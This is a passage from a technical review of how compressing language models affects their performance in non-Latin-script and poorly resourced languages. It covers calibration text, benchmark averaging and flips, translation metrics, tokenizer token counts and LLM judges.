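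This comparison is rough, since Marie and Fujita warn that COMET scores are reliable only within a single language pair. Which languages lose more also depends on the model. With the same 2-bit format, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 29.4 points in Bengali and 10.0 in Zulu. But its Zulu score was only 45.5 before compression, compared with 75.6 for Bengali, so it had less Zulu ability to lose.

Perplexity results from Chimoto and colleagues also suggest that script matters less than resources. Of their ten test languages, only Chinese uses a non-Latin script. Not counting Swahili, six are poorly resourced African languages. The table shows how much 4-bit compression raised perplexity in six of the ten. "Plain" means simple rounding with no calibration text, and the other columns use GPTQ calibrated on either English or a balanced mix of all ten languages.

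| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: plain | English | Ten languages | Qwen2.5 7B: plain | English | Ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 13% | 12% | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| French | 11% | 17% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| Chinese | 16% | 29% | 13% | 8% | 17% | 6% |
| isiXhosa | 22% | 29% | 12% | 6% | 7% | 2% |
| Yoruba | 24% | 28% | 12% | 9% | 9% | 3% |
| Hausa | 42% | 73% | 30% | 11% | 11% | 5% |

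With plain rounding, Llama's perplexity rose only slightly more in Chinese than in English. It rose more in isiXhosa, Yoruba and Hausa, even though they use the Latin alphabet. But Qwen degraded only slightly in every language, and English was among the worst affected. A shortage of training text therefore seems to make a language more vulnerable to compression in some models but not in all.

In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) hid a fact in a long text and asked five models to find it, in 26 languages. At 4 bits, other languages lost more than English, but neither a language's script nor its resources predicted how much it lost. GPTQ did slightly more harm in non-Latin scripts, while NF4 did more harm in Latin ones. Under NF4, well-resourced languages lost an average of 14 points and poorly resourced ones lost 8.4.

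### English-only calibration

Because GPTQ fits its adjustments to the calibration text, calibrating only on English may preserve the model's performance in English but worsen it in other languages. This explanation is easier to test than those based on script or training data, because a developer can change the calibration text and compress the same model again.

Chimoto and colleagues compared eight calibration sets of equal size, five in a single language and three multilingual. In Llama, English-calibrated GPTQ produced higher perplexity than plain rounding in all nine non-English languages. The balanced ten-language set cut the perplexity increase in Chinese from 29% to 13%, almost the same as in English. In Qwen, English calibration raised perplexity by 17% in Chinese and 7% in English. With the balanced set, the increase was smaller in Chinese than in English.

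The paper's largest gain, an average of 3.52 perplexity points, comes from this switch to balanced calibration in Llama. More than half of that gain comes from isiXhosa and Sesotho, which already had the highest perplexities. The effect on test accuracy was small. Llama's average on a multilingual exam rose from 48.9% to 50.2%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points on each figure, and its average on a reasoning test didn't change. The gains with AWQ were much smaller, and those results are hard to interpret because the compressed Llama model had lower perplexity than the original in six of the ten languages.

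Calibrating in the target language doesn't always help. Qwen's Chinese perplexity was about as high after Chinese-only calibration as after English-only calibration, so the benefit may come from variety in the text. *Frequency Matters* (2026) reports that a compressed model did better on Spanish exam questions after calibration in Chinese than in Spanish. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) found that matching the language tended to improve GPTQ's results on Llama 3 8B, but found no clear pattern in which mixtures of languages worked best.

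Calibration also matters less with some other methods. Marie and Fujita tested GGUF, a popular format for personal computers, which uses calibration text only to estimate which weights matter most. At 4 bits, switching from English to Bengali text made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B's translations into Bengali. At 2 bits, the switch raised the score from 44.9 to 48.0, but the uncompressed model scored 75.6, so it recovered about a tenth of the loss.

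Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, quantized Llama 3.3 70B with the same family of formats. They calibrated it in English, Norwegian or Malayalam and found no significant difference in the scores. Their title is broader than their evidence, because they tested the model only in English and Norwegian, which both use the Latin alphabet.

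### Separating the explanations

The strongest evidence that script is a separate cause is the clean split in Thomas's perplexity results. Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Arabic did much worse than French and Spanish, even though all four are fairly well resourced. But Thomas calibrated both models on English alone. When Chimoto and colleagues tested a larger Qwen model, calibrating on English made Chinese lose more than English, and calibrating on a balanced set removed the difference. English calibration could also explain much of Thomas's split, but nobody seems to have repeated the 3-bit test with balanced calibration.

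The evidence therefore favors two causes over script itself. Languages with little training text lose more when a model is compressed, at least in some models, and English-only calibration adds to the loss when developers use GPTQ. Neither cause explains every result, and script could still contribute indirectly through the tokenizer.

A cleaner experiment would compress one model three times, using no calibration text, English text and balanced text. It would then test each version in several languages for each combination of script and resource level. If script matters in itself, Japanese should lose more than French, and Malayalam more than Zulu, even without calibration. Some of the data already exists, since Marie and Fujita have released their compressed models' translations for all 55 languages but report scores for only six.

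Serbian would allow an even closer comparison, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin scripts. A researcher could test a model on the same questions in each script before and after compression, keeping the grammar, vocabulary and meaning identical. The researcher would still have to account for how much Serbian text in each script the model was trained on.

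## Why can a benchmark score hold steady while answers get worse?

Benchmarks can miss a loss of quality in any language, including English. Developers average scores from tests that compression affects very differently, and some tests are too easy to show damage or check only a single letter of output. A compressed model can also get some questions newly wrong and as many others newly right, which leaves the total unchanged. Most of these problems affect French as much as Japanese, which helps explain why the gap between benchmark scores and human ratings was about as large in French as in Japanese.

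### Averaging

The 1.7% drop that Marchisio and colleagues report for Japanese is an average of six relative changes, one of which was much larger than the rest. The table shows all six for the 4-bit version of Command R+ that the human raters judged, with French and Korean for comparison. The researchers calculated the percentages from unrounded scores.

| Test | Japanese score | Japanese | French | Korean |
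|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 63.0 → 58.0 | −7.9% | −2.3% | no test |
| Multiple-choice exam | 64.4 → 62.8 | −2.5% | −0.6% | −1.9% |
| Translation from English | 33.1 → 33.9 | +2.6% | +0.8% | +0.5% |
| Translation into English | 29.5 → 29.3 | −0.7% | −0.3% | −0.9% |
| Replying in the prompt's language | 98.6 → 97.4 | −1.2% | +0.4% | 0.0% |
| Replying in another language on request | 93.1 → 92.8 | −0.3% | +0.1% | −0.5% |
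| Average | | −1.7% | −0.3% | −0.6% |

Without the math test, the Japanese average would have been −0.4%. The rise in one translation score also cancels out the drop on the exam, although better translations don't help someone who asks the model a chemistry question. The math result is a little noisy. The test has 250 problems, so a 5-point drop is 12 or 13 of them, and one of the 8-bit versions scored 1.7 points below the original.

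The averages for different languages also cover different tests. If Korean had a math test and lost as much on it as Japanese did, its average would be −1.8%. English has only three tests: the exam, the math problems and replying in English. Its average fell by 2.0%, which looks worse than the Japanese figure only because English has no translation scores to dilute its losses. On the same three tests, the average drop was 3.9% in Japanese and 0.8% in French.

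An average can also leave out the ability that suffered most. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a 4-bit AWQ version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its average on six older English benchmarks rose from 81.9 to 82.2, but its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, fell from 76.2 to 47.5. A developer who ran only the older benchmarks would have missed this. A drop that large may come from a fault in that particular version, since a 4-bit GPTQ version lost only 3.3 points.

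Speech models can lose abilities in the same way. Geng, Ji and Xu (2026), in *Text Scores Do Not Establish Performance on Lexically Non-Diagnostic Speech Tasks*, compressed Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, to an average of 6 bits. Its BLEU score for translating English speech into German fell only from 20.36 to 20.22, but the model identified the speaker's emotion in 340 of 512 recordings, down from 359. The actors spoke the same two sentences with every emotion, so no test of the words alone could detect this loss.

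### Ceilings

A test that a model passes easily won't show moderate damage. Suppose a test passes any reply with a quality of at least 40 out of 100, and a model's replies range from 60 to 90. If compression takes 10 points off every reply, they all still pass, and the score stays at 100%.

Scores on language-identification tests can hold steady while answers get worse. Across nine languages, the original Command R+ replied in the language of the prompt 99.2% of the time. The 4-bit version that the raters judged also scored 99.2%, and the crudest 4-bit version scored 99.3%. Yet the crudest version's win rate was 25.9% below an even split when GPT-4 judged its answers to the hard prompts.

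Replying in a different language from the prompt is harder, and the original model did so 91.5% of the time. The score had room to change, but it moved in the wrong direction, rising to 92.8% for the most heavily compressed version. In Arabic it rose from 93.0% to 95.8%. A developer who relied on this test would have concluded that the harshest compression improved the model.

Including an easy test also shrinks the average loss. English scores fell by 1.7% on the exam and 4.4% on math, an average of about 3%. Adding the language test, on which the model scored 100% before and after compression, reduces the average loss to 2%.

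### Answers that change in both directions

Accuracy measures how many questions a model answers correctly, not which ones. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. If compression makes eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, the model still scores 70, although 16 answers have changed.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) named these changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models in six ways and tested them on seven English benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Every method produced many flips except one that stored only the weights in 8 bits.

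It's surprising that the flips nearly balance, because a random disturbance should do more harm than good when three of a question's four options are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. On the MMLU exam, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

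Suppose the model gets 630 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, about 32 right answers become wrong, and about 49 wrong answers change. If 40% of those 49 change to the correct option, about 20 become right. About 52 answers have then switched between right and wrong, but the score has fallen by only 1.2 points.

Perplexity can hide changes in a similar way. If a model gives each of two correct tokens a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If compression changes those probabilities to 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is still 4.

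Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, later found the same balance in individual word choices across 802 altered copies of 19 models. Where a model's top two choices were close, compression typically moved them closer together 50.4% of the time and further apart the rest of the time. The texts were in English, Portuguese and programming code, so the study can't show whether the result differs for non-Latin scripts.

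In principle, far more answers could change without changing the score. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) points out that two models could each get half of a set of yes/no questions right and disagree on every one. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models, each with 60% accuracy, may share correct answers on as few as 20% of the questions.

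Their measurements are less convincing than their proof. On a science test, the original Llama 3.2 3B scored 74.1%, while its 8-bit and 4-bit versions all scored about 62–63%. Since 8-bit compression rarely does that much damage, the researchers may have tested the original under different conditions. They also overstate the number of flips. In one comparison, both versions of a model were right on 68.2% of the questions, and the paper counts the other 31.8% as flips, including questions that both versions got wrong. The accuracy figures imply that 15.4% flipped.

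Flips can explain why accuracy stays level, but they show only that a model has changed, not that it has become worse. If compression improved as many answers as it spoiled, human raters would have split evenly between the two versions of Command R+. On the hard prompts they preferred the original, so changes to written replies must do harm more often than good.

### One letter or a whole reply

On a multiple-choice test, the model's entire answer can be one token, such as "B". A reply to a real request may take hundreds of tokens, and each one depends on those before it.

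*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version compressed to 5.7 bits per weight. Given the same preceding text, both versions chose the same next token more than 96% of the time. If they differ on 4% of tokens, they would choose different letters on about four in 100 multiple-choice questions, and different tokens about eight times in a 200-token reply. Most of these differences may be harmless, such as one synonym in place of another. But if one in 20 introduces an error, about a third of replies will contain an error.

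Changes to a long reply are also less likely to cancel out. A wrong exam answer can become right by luck, but a random change to a good explanation is more likely to spoil it than improve it, and the model then continues from that mistake.

Dutta and colleagues found some evidence of this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. GPT-4 graded the replies out of 10. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B scored 7.02 and the original scored 7.43, although the 4-bit model's accuracy on MMLU was within 1% of the original's. The researchers also read the replies and found that when a prompt asked the 4-bit model to start every sentence with an A, it capitalized the second word of each sentence. When another asked for books published after 1980, its list included some from 1954.

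The researchers selected these cases from about 30 with similar problems, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. The scores were also inconsistent. A 4-bit version of the smaller Llama 2 13B scored 6.81, up from 6.52, an increase they attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading.

The exam in the Command R+ study requires the model to use even less of the language being tested. In the Korean version, Marchisio and colleagues kept the letters A to D and the word "Answer" in English, so the model had to read Korean but never write it. The French exam didn't require the model to write French either.

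The math test is closer to a real task because the model has to write out a solution. For the 4-bit version that the raters judged, scores fell more on math than on the exam in all six languages that had both tests, including English. But the program checks only the final number, so awkward Japanese in the solution doesn't lower the score.

### Translation scores

BLEU rewards words shared with a reference translation, so an awkward translation can score higher than a natural one. Suppose the reference is "I have not seen him since last week". The clumsy "I have not him seen since last week" matches it on all eight words and four of seven adjacent word pairs. The natural "I haven't seen him for a week" matches it on only four of seven words and one of six pairs.

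A compressed model can therefore produce stiffer translations without scoring lower. This may have happened when Command R+'s score for translating into Japanese rose, but the human raters judged replies to open-ended prompts, so their ratings don't show whether it did.

COMET and other trained metrics can give conflicting results on whether compression did any harm. *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (Gowda, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 WMT compression competition, which Gowda also helped organize. The entry used Gemma 3 12B to translate Czech into German and English into Chinese and Egyptian Arabic.

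Gowda used several metrics to score how the original model and a 4-bit version translated 1,121 passages. For each metric, Gowda drew 4,000 random test sets from those passages and counted how often the original scored better. A figure near 50% means the metric couldn't separate the two versions. The last column gives the estimated number of passages each metric would need to detect a loss.

| Metric | Original scored better | Passages needed |
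|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-XXL, with reference translations | 100% | 172 |
| chrF, averaged over passages | 100% | 258 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 98.2% | 989 |
| CometKiwi22 | 73.0% | 12,100 |
| COMET22 | 58.7% | 85,100 |
| Cometoid | 41.4% | none: 4-bit version scored higher |

COMET22 showed no clear loss, while MetricX showed a loss in every random test set. The scoring method doesn't fully explain this disagreement. Like BLEU, chrF measures overlap with a reference, though it compares character sequences, and it detected a difference that several trained metrics missed.

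Gowda gave most weight to MetricX because it ranked near the top for agreement with professional human ratings at WMT in 2024, while chrF ranked much lower. But nobody rated these translations, so Gowda describes the difference as a change in the metric and doesn't claim that readers would notice it.

The competition's overall results don't settle the question, because Gowda and colleagues had no human ratings either. Their comparison also combines all three language pairs, so it can't show whether the metrics' results conflict more for Chinese or Arabic than for German.

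### Are these problems worse outside Latin scripts?

Some of these problems could be worse in non-Latin-script languages, but the differences look small where a language is well resourced.

Missing tests may hide some of the decline, but they affect Latin-script languages too. The math test covers Japanese and Chinese but not Korean or Arabic, so the Korean and Arabic averages leave out the task that compression harms most. It also leaves out Italian and Portuguese. Of the 21 languages in the Aya 23 reading test, the math test covers three of the nine that use non-Latin scripts and three of the 12 that use the Latin alphabet. Marchisio and colleagues warn that benchmarks and human raters are harder to find for severely under-represented languages. That is a problem of resources, so it affects Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, as well as Amharic, which does not.

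Scores near chance may also hide degradation, because even a badly degraded model can get about 25% on a four-option exam by guessing. After 4-bit compression, the smaller Aya 23 model's exam score fell from 51.0 to 49.0 in French (−3.9%) and from 39.7 to 38.4 in Hindi (−3.3%). Counting only the points above 25, Hindi lost more than French, 8.8% compared with 7.7%.

For most languages, counting only the points above chance makes little difference to the comparison between scripts. Before compression, the same model averaged 49.8% in nine Latin-script languages and 45.3% in five in other scripts, so the adjustment would multiply a typical loss by 2.0 in the first group and 2.2 in the second. For Command R+, the multiplier is about 1.6 in both French and Japanese.

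On tests where guessing doesn't help, a low starting score can make a loss look larger. The smaller Aya model solved 12.8% of the Japanese math problems before compression and 7.2% after. That is a relative drop of 43.8%, but it amounts to only 14 problems.

Language identification may be a weaker check for a language with its own script. A program can recognize Korean by its letters even when the sentences are garbled, but it needs recognizable words to tell French from Spanish. In practice, the original Command R+ scored 100% in Korean and 99.6% in French, so the test was close to its ceiling in both.

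Flips are more common on harder tests, so they may also be more common in languages that a model knows less well. With one 4-bit method, Dutta and colleagues found that 8–16% of answers flipped on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. None of these studies compares flips between scripts.

In every language, picking a letter on a multiple-choice question is different from writing a reply, but the difference could matter more where the tokenizer splits text into more pieces. Translated questions and the way metrics divide text into words could add further differences between languages.

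There is little reason to expect a much smaller gap in French than in Japanese, because in both languages the exam required only a letter as an answer, scores on the language tests were near the maximum, and translation scores hardly fell. About two-thirds of the difference between the two benchmark averages comes from math, where the French score fell much less. Raters reported almost the same loss in both languages on the hard prompts, so the smaller drop in French benchmark scores made the French gap slightly larger.

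## What part does tokenization play?

Compression might do more harm in languages that a model needs more tokens to write, because each token is another chance to make a mistake. Multiple-choice benchmarks wouldn't detect this harm. But no experiment has yet shown that extra tokens make compression losses larger. There is better evidence that tokenization distorts some of the metrics, which split text in ways that don't suit Japanese, Thai or Hindi.

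### How a tokenizer is built

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. A computer stores text as bytes, and the standard encoding, UTF-8, needs one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for a Hindi, Chinese, Japanese or Korean character. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, describe the usual version of BPE, which starts with a vocabulary of just the 256 possible bytes. A program then builds up the vocabulary from a large sample of text:

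1. It counts how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs.
2. It adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token.
3. It joins that pair wherever it occurs in the sample, then returns to step 1.

The program stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

The English word "is" has two bytes, so one merge turns it into a single token. The Hindi word for "is", है, has two characters of three bytes each, so it takes five merges. Each merge has to be frequent enough to be added to the vocabulary. In a mostly English sample, common English words fill most of the vocabulary, and the program stops before it has assembled many Hindi words.

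The trained tokenizer splits new text into bytes and applies the merges it learned in training, in the same order. Pieces it can't merge remain separate tokens, and in the worst case every byte is its own token. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

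The sample can also favor odd words over common ones. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a single token for ゼウス, Japanese for Zeus, but Petrov and colleagues found that it splits 言, an everyday character meaning "say", into three tokens.

Scarce text only partly explains the differences. Ahia's group trained tokenizers on translations of the same text, with one language for each script, so that every language had equal coverage. Some scripts still needed more tokens than others, even with a vocabulary of 50,000.

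### Token counts in practice

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages, before and after a change of tokenizer. The table shows the start of the greeting in six of them, but the counts cover the whole greeting.

| Language | Start of the greeting | GPT-4's tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Hello, my name is GPT-4o. | 27 | 24 |
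| French | Bonjour, je m'appelle GPT-4o. | 31 | 28 |
| Japanese | こんにちは、私の名前はGPT-4oです。 | 37 | 26 |
| Arabic | مرحبًا، اسمي جي بي تي-4o. | 53 | 26 |
| Hindi | नमस्ते, मेरा नाम जीपीटी-4o है। | 90 | 31 |
| Telugu | నమస్కారము, నా పేరు జీపీటీ-4o. | 159 | 45 |

With the newer tokenizer, the Hindi token count fell from more than three times the English count to about 1.3 times. But a short greeting understates the gap. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences and found that Hindi needed 1.57 times as many as English. The next table gives their ratios for six languages of India. It includes Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages.

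| Language | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 4.41 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo (Latin alphabet) | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Newer models still use some of these tokenizers. GPT-5 has the same one as GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro splits ordinary text exactly as DeepSeek-V3 does.

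The number of tokens a script needs can depend heavily on the tokenizer. Writing Hindi in Latin letters cuts the token count by 60% with GPT-4's tokenizer but raises it by 8% with GPT-4o's. The Latin alphabet doesn't guarantee a low count, since Mizo uses it and needs nearly twice as many tokens as English with every tokenizer in the table.

### More tokens, more chances to err

Suppose a model has the same small chance of making an error at every token, and that errors are independent of one another. Then:

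chance of an error-free answer = (1 − error rate per token)^(number of tokens)

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of error, 74% of 300-token English answers contain no errors. Marathi needs three times as many tokens for the same content with DeepSeek's tokenizer, so only 41% of equivalent Marathi answers would be error-free. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Marathi needs 1.82 times as many tokens, and 58% would be error-free.

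That calculation compares two languages after compression. To see how much compression itself costs, suppose the error rate was 0.05% before and 0.1% after.

| | 300-token answer | 900-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free before compression | 86% | 64% |
| Error-free after compression | 74% | 41% |
| Loss | 12 points | 23 points |

The same change to the model does nearly twice as much damage in the language with more tokens. A test with single-letter answers would not detect this extra damage, so such benchmarks would understate the damage more in that language.

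The assumption that every token carries the same independent risk of error is weak. The later pieces of a word are usually much easier to predict than the first. If a model can go wrong only at the start of a word, splitting each word into three tokens adds no risk, and the 900-token answer is error-free as often as the 300-token one. Errors also tend to cluster because a model often builds on its earlier mistakes, so the same total number of errors leaves more answers error-free than if errors were independent.

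In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to testing the idea. They took Qwen3.8-27B, an already trained model, and reduced its vocabulary to single bytes and a few special symbols. They then trained the model further until it could read and write one byte at a time.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the median output grew from 607 tokens to 1,382. If every wrong answer came from an independent error at some token, the score would have fallen from 94.0% to about 87%, but it rose to 95.4%. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, outputs became three times as long and the score fell from 97.0% to 93.0%, close to the 91% that the same calculation predicts. But when the model answered GSM8K without reasoning first, its score barely changed (96.4% to 96.0%).

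The model's score on a Chinese exam fell from 89.9% to 85.4%. Lost knowledge may explain this better than extra tokens do. When the researchers asked which of four characters sounded like another, the byte version was right 57.5% of the time, down from 96.5%. Zhang and colleagues think it had not fully relearned the information it had learned about each character, which is now a sequence of three bytes. It could still write the characters, making only one mistake when it copied 24,252 of them. An error rate of 0.1% per byte would have produced about 70 mistakes.

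The extra training makes this an imperfect test of the formula. Both versions also had 8-bit weights, with no 16-bit versions for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting text into bytes makes a model degrade more under compression.

Hossain and colleagues hypothesize that Bangla's longer token sequences let more rounding error build up. Their tests provide little evidence about this because the models never wrote an answer; the program only compared the probabilities of ready-made ones. The loss that prompted the idea also came from the doubtful GPT-OSS file.

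### Broken characters

Splitting text into bytes also creates the risk that a token contains only part of a character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) lists Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+ among the models whose tokenizers allow this. To write such a character, the model has to produce several correct tokens in a row. The characters 言 ("say") and 計 ("measure") share their first two bytes, so a mistake in the third can turn one into the other. Other mistakes produce bytes that don't form any character, and the reader sees the symbol � instead.

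Tokens of this kind may be a weakness even before compression. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found that many of them are under-trained, meaning they rarely or never appeared in the model's training text.

The problem is probably small in well-resourced languages. Before Zhang's group converted it, Qwen3.8 handled 99.4% of Chinese characters without breaking them into bytes. Santali is at much greater risk, since it takes almost 14 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer. A program could easily count broken characters before and after compression, but no study seems to have done so.

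### Do extra tokens make a model worse?

Models tend to be less accurate in languages that need more tokens per word. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared tokens per word with exam accuracy in 16 African languages, for ten models and five subjects. Accuracy was lower where words took more tokens in all 50 combinations of model and subject. The relationship remained statistically significant in 12 of them after a correction for the number of tests, and in those 12 each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

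These results don't show that the extra tokens cause the drop. A language that is rare in the training text usually gets few merges in the tokenizer, and the model also has less text to learn it from. Lundin and colleagues say that their study doesn't separate the effect of tokenization from the effect of having less training text.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tries to statistically separate the effect of token counts from that of a language's share of web text. It measures how strongly a model represents its role as an assistant in each of 30 languages, and how closely that representation resembles the English one. Web share predicted both measures even after controlling for token counts. After controlling for web share, token counts no longer predicted the strength of the representation, though they still had a smaller link with its similarity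 to English.

More tokens per word does not always mean a weaker model. *LAMB* (2026) compares models of the Latin language and finds that those with more tokens per word generally score lower. But the LAMB model, which the researchers trained on different text from its tokenizer, has the most tokens per word of any Latin-only model and also the top scores. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models use about 30% more tokens than earlier Claude models for the same text, but this increase alone is not evidence that the newer models are weaker.

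A better test is to change the tokenizer and keep the training text the same. *TokSuite* (2025) did this with models of about a billion weights in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, and found notable differences in performance. However, each model trained on the same number of tokens, so models whose tokenizers cut text into fewer pieces trained on more text. That could improve them for reasons unrelated to how their tokenizers split words.

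In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind, training 123 models with 54 tokenizers on the same mixture of 31 languages. Their main measure was bits per byte, which is how badly a model predicts a text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Unlike perplexity, it allows a fair comparison between tokenizers, because a text's length in bytes doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits it.

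Changing the tokenizer affected the model's performance in every language by more than chance would explain, and the effect varied most in languages with little training text. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training sample made the model worse at that language in all 31 cases, with the largest declines in Chinese and Korean. So a poor tokenizer can harm a model, at least at this size (1.27 billion weights).

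But giving a language more of the vocabulary didn't reliably help. In one experiment, the researchers gave the largest shares of the tokenizer's sample to the languages with the least training text. Tamil got the largest share, which should have reduced its token count, yet its score worsened more than that of any other language. The damage was about half as large when the model saw each training document only once. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn the extra tokens properly.

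They also found that much of the apparent benefit of using fewer tokens came from the amount of text each model had read. In three of the four ways they adjusted for that amount, the link between fewer tokens and better prediction was no longer significant. Their results can't separate the effects of script and resources either, because the two overlap in their 31 languages.

None of these experiments measured the effect of model compression. Marchisio and colleagues list tokenizer choice among the design decisions that favor a few well-resourced languages, but they didn't test its effect on their results. No published study appears to have changed the tokenizer, kept the training text the same, and measured how much performance the model lost when compressed. Meister's group has released its models, so another team could compress them to 4 bits and check whether, within a single language,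 the models that use more tokens lose more performance.

### The judge has a tokenizer too

An LLM judge processes answers through its own tokenizer. If splitting Odia words into many tokens makes the language harder for a model to write, it may also make it harder for a judge to read, and the judge could then miss mistakes in the answers.

The Command R+ results don't clearly show that GPT-4 Turbo departs further from human raters in languages that its tokenizer splits into more tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer needs 2.3 times as many tokens for Japanese as for English, and 1.55 times as many for Spanish. GPT-4 Turbo's results were further from the human raters' in Japanese than in Spanish on the easier prompts but closer on the hard ones, and chance could explain both differences.

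Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that judges tend to give higher scores in languages where they are less certain. The pattern held for measures of uncertainty that don't use token probabilities, such as how much a judge's verdicts vary when it repeats the task, so it is unlikely to be just a side effect of counting tokens. But nobody seems to have tested judges that differ only in their tokenizers, so it is still unknown whether the way text is split into tokens causes any of their errors.

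### How metrics split text

BLEU counts matching words, so a program has to decide where words begin and end. In English it can mostly rely on spaces, but Japanese, Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words. Suppose the reference translation is 私は猫が好きです ("I like cats") and a model writes 私は犬が好きです ("I like dogs"). The number of matches depends on how the program splits the sentence:

| Method | Matches |
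|---|---|
| Split at spaces | 0 of 1 |
| Split into words | 5 of 6 |
| Split into characters | 7 of 8 |

sacreBLEU, the standard program for computing BLEU, has a word splitter for Japanese and splits Chinese into characters. It also offers a general method that works for Thai. A developer who forgets to choose one of these gets scores close to zero for both the original model and the compressed one, which leaves almost no room for a loss to show. Command R+ scored about 33 when translating into Japanese, so the program must have split that text into smaller units. Even with a sensible method, the choice affects the size of a loss, because one wrong word costs less when the program counts characters.

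ROUGE, a similar measure for summaries, can fail more seriously. Google's widely used `rouge_score` package has a default setting that keeps only the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9. Consider these two summaries:

- 売上は2024年に5%増えた ("Sales rose 5% in 2024")
- 売上は2024年に5%減った ("Sales fell 5% in 2024")

The program reduces both to "2024 5" and reports a perfect match, although they have opposite meanings. If a Japanese summary contains no digits or Latin letters, nothing remains and the score is zero. The setting also turns the French word "élève" into "l" and "ve", but most French text survives. Developers can avoid the problem by supplying their own tokenizer. The compression results for Command R+ didn't use ROUGE, so this problem can't explain the gap between its benchmark scores and human ratings.

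Trained metrics also use tokenizers, though these may cause less trouble. The standard version of COMET uses a multilingual model called XLM-R. By Petrov's count, XLM-R's tokenizer needs only 1.11 times as many tokens for Japanese as for English and 1.18 times as many for Arabic, but 4.43 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

Perplexity has a subtler problem because it averages over tokens. When a tokenizer splits words into many pieces, the pieces that are easy to predict lower the average. Zhou and colleagues measured the surprisal that reward models' base models assigned to the same answers in 23 languages. Total surprisal varied 2.6-fold across the languages, while the average per token was almost the same.

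Averaging over tokens can also make a loss from compression look smaller. In Thomas's 3-bit test, Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity rose by a factor of 1.35 in English and 2.73 in Hindi. The natural logarithm of each factor gives the extra surprise per token, which is 0.30 in English and 1.00 in Hindi, a little over three times as much. But Arimbur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's tokenizer needs 4.43 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, so the extra surprise for the same content is about 15 times as large in Hindi.

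That estimate is rough because the two studies used different texts, and it measures prediction rather than the quality of answers. It still shows how a per-token score can understate degradation in a language whose text the tokenizer splits into many pieces. Meister's group recommends also reporting total bits per sentence on translations of the same text, so that the content is the same in every language.

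## Can an LLM judge notice the loss in these languages?

LLM judges can often tell which of two answers is better in a non-Latin-script language, but they are less reliable when they score one answer at a time. Many give scores that are too high in languages with little training text, and some barely distinguish good writing from bad. Inflated scores don't hide degradation if the judge inflates them equally for the original model and the compressed one, because the difference between the scores stays the same. But a judge that often picks the wrong winner makes a loss look smaller than it is.

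Most of the evidence comes from judges rating different models or single texts, not one model before and after compression, so applying it to a compression test takes some extra calculation.

### Top marks for almost everything

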